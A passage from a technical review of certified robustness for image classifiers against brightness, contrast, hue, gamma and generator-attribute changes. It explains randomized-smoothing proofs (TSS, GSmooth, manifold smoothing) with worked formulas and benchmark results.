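Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies. Since the class shares add up to 1, pB can be set to 1 − pA, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

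Suppose σ = 0.4 and 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the label "frog". The true share might be slightly below 90 per cent, so the method uses a cautious estimate, about 89.7 per cent, that is too high at most once in a thousand times. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, so R = 0.4 × 1.265, or about 0.51.

The formula is derived from the worst classifier that would still produce this vote. That classifier labels a copy "frog" if the random change is at most 1.265σ and mislabels every brighter copy. If the attacker brightens the image by b, every random copy also becomes brighter by b, and the share of "frog" votes falls to Φ(1.265 − b/σ). That share reaches one half when b = 1.265σ. No other classifier with the same initial vote share loses votes faster.

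The false-certificate rate of one in a thousand applies to each image, so the expected number of false certificates in a test of 500 images is at most 0.5.

### Brightness and contrast together

Contrast complicates the proof because it also multiplies any random brightness change already added. If the attacker turns each pixel value x into (1 + c) × x + b, the condition of Li and colleagues amounts to:

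√((ln(1 + c) / σ)² + (b / τ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃A)

σ and τ are the noise levels for contrast and brightness, and p̃A is a reduced version of pA that allows for the multiplication. When the attacker lowers the contrast, it is:

p̃A = 2 × Φ((1 + c) × Φ⁻¹((1 + pA) / 2)) − 1

Suppose both noise levels are 0.4 and pA is 0.95. For a 20 per cent cut in contrast and a brightness change of 0.2, the left side is 0.75. p̃A is 0.883, so the right side is 1.19 and the proof succeeds. For a 40 per cent cut in contrast and a brightness change of 0.4, the left side rises to 1.62, and the proof succeeds only if pA is at least 0.999.

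Li and colleagues ran the certification on 500 test images from each dataset. In the table, the certified column gives the percentage of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee. The other two columns give accuracy under attacks that search for damaging settings.

| Dataset | Permitted change | Certified | Smoothed, under attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
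| MNIST | Brightness ±0.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness ±0.4 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | Brightness ±0.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| MNIST | Brightness ±0.5, contrast ±50% | 97.6 | 98.0 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness ±0.4, contrast ±40% | 82.4 | 85.8 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet | Brightness ±0.4, contrast ±40% | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |

The ordinary ImageNet network was 74.4 per cent accurate on unaltered photographs, so the guarantee for brightness reduces accuracy only slightly. This is partly because Li and colleagues trained their networks on randomly altered images before smoothing the networks. More noise allows a larger radius for the same vote but makes the pictures harder to classify. In the brightness test on ImageNet, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 73.2 to 69.4 per cent. The main practical drawback is time, since certifying one ImageNet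 photograph took about 200 to 2,000 seconds.

Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, extended this kind of proof to gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power and so brightens or darkens the mid-tones most. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they certified 66 per cent of images for powers between 1 and 2. For brightness changes, they certified 69 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for TSS under the same limits.

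### The problem of clipping

TSS requires that two colour changes in a row amount to a single change of the same kind. Li and colleagues call such a change resolvable. For example, adding 0.1 to the brightness and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3, but brightness changes always combine this way only if pixel values may exceed 1. In an ordinary image file, brightening a value of 0.9 by 0.3 gives 1, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of the original 0.9.

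Li and colleagues leave clipping out of their brightness and contrast changes. Their proof therefore covers a brightened image with values above 1, which an attacker could not save as an ordinary file, but doesn't strictly cover the clipped version that the attacker would submit. Semantify-NN includes clipping in its extra layers. The difference may hardly matter for small changes to a well-exposed photograph, but a change of 0.4 would clip large parts of many pictures.

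### Smoothing over hue

Two hue shifts combine into a single shift by their sum, and hue shifts never need clipping, so smoothing should work well against them. If the random hue shifts are drawn evenly from the whole colour wheel, an attacker's extra shift leaves their distribution unchanged. The vote shares then stay the same apart from small rounding effects, so no hue shift of the whole image can change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

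A classifier whose prediction cannot change with hue cannot use overall hue at all, so it could not rely on colour to tell a lime from a lemon. It might still lose little accuracy on ImageNet as a whole. Lengyel and colleagues' network with colour jitter was only slightly less accurate on hue-shifted ImageNet photographs than on the originals, although they did not combine its answers by vote.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, certified hue shifts on CIFAR-10 by smoothing, as well as combined changes in saturation and brightness. Their certified accuracy for hue was almost the same as the measured accuracy of a network trained on random hue shifts. But they prove something weaker than TSS does. Their guarantee concerns average accuracy over a whole collection of images whose average shift is at most ε:

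fall in accuracy ≤ erf(ε / (2√2 × σ))

This version applies to normally distributed noise. The function erf is a standard one that rises from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. The attacker may divide the budget unevenly, for example by leaving nine images unchanged and shifting the tenth by 1.0, so the result does not guarantee the prediction for any particular image. However, the smoothed model needs only one random copy per image.

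### GSmooth: changes without a simple algebra

Many image changes are not resolvable even without clipping. Pixelating a picture twice, for example, is generally not the same as pixelating it once at another setting. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, deal with such changes by training a second network to imitate them:

altered image = H(F1(θ) + F2(x))

F1 encodes the setting θ, F2 encodes the image x, and H draws the result. The addition in the middle restores some of the missing algebra. A second kind of random noise, added at that point, covers the part of the change that still doesn't add up. The radius is:

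R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2M), where M = max √(1/σ1² + D²/σ2²)

σ1 is the noise in the setting, σ2 is the noise inside the imitating network, and D measures how far the change departs from simple addition. If D is zero, this is the same formula as for brightness. With σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.1 and D = 0.2, M is 2.83, and a vote of 90 per cent gives a radius of 0.45 instead of 0.64.

The imitation is never perfect, so Hao and colleagues prove that with an error of at most e, the radius is still at least 1 − A × e times its original size, where A depends on the imitating network. The guarantee for the real change depends on knowing the largest values of D and e. If a search misses the maximum of either, the certified radius could be too large.

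GSmooth did about as well as TSS on combined brightness and contrast changes, certifying 82.5 per cent of images in CIFAR-10 and 42.3 per cent in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Unlike TSS, it can also handle pixelation and zoom blur, against which it certified 45.3 per cent and 44.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images respectively. Hao and colleagues did not test it on ImageNet.

### Proofs over a generator's attributes

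No formula turns a face into the same face with glasses, but an image generator can supply the change. If z is the list of numbers from which a generator G draws a face, and s is the direction that adds glasses, a verifier can try to prove that:

F(G(z + t × s)) = F(G(z)) for every t from 0 to δ

This approach uses the same idea as Semantify-NN, but with a generator in place of the colour layers. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) describes deterministic and probabilistic proofs along a line between two of the lists of numbers that the generator takes as input. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) describes GCert, which first adjusts the generator so that each direction changes a separate property and the pictures change continuously along it.

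The proof applies only to the generator's images, so it doesn't cover styles of glasses that the generator cannot produce. If the generator's "glasses" direction also makes people look older, the guarantee covers the two changes together but not glasses alone. The proof also starts from the generated image G(z), which may differ slightly from the photograph that z is meant to represent.

A proof along one line also leaves out most of what attribute attacks do. It could cover an attack that changes a single attribute value, as some of Joshi and colleagues' attacks did, but not SemanticAdv, which mixes hundreds of thousands of internal features separately.

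### New certificates in 2026

Two methods from 2026 certify changes without a hand-written formula or a generator, but their guarantees are harder to connect to a particular change in a photograph.

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, work with models such as CLIP, which turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings and choose the label whose text is closest to the image. A pair of phrases, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", defines a direction of change. The method rotates the relevant part of the image's embedding through an angle φ and leaves the rest alone. Each label's score then has the form:

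A × cos φ + B × sin φ + C

The method can solve exactly for the angles at which two labels tie, so it can divide the whole range into intervals in which the predicted label is known. In one example, the label changes from "gyoza" to "samosa" 77 per cent of the way towards "triangular".

This result is deterministic. Yang and colleagues also apply the method to changes of style and scene, and a pair of phrases naming two colours could specify a colour change in the same way. But the proof covers only a path through the embeddings. Nothing proves that repainting a real object would move its embedding along that path, so the certificate does not rule out a successful colour attack on the pixels.

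In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) keep the random vote but choose the noise from data. For each image, they find the 500 most similar images in a collection and add noise mainly in the directions in which those images differ. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the method certified a smile classifier on 92 per cent of images at a noise setting of 0.5, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet, where they added the noise to a list of recognised concepts instead of to pixels, the method certified 63.8 per cent of images, compared with 0 per cent for ordinary smoothing.

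The same setting can produce different amounts of noise in the two methods, because one applies it equally in every direction and the other scales it by how much the neighbours vary. The directions are also unlabelled, and one of them might mix hue with lighting and pose.

A more serious limitation is that the proof uses the noise chosen for the original image even after the image is altered. A deployed system would receive only the altered image, so it would have to look up that image's neighbours and might choose different noise. If it did, the proof would not apply to its prediction.
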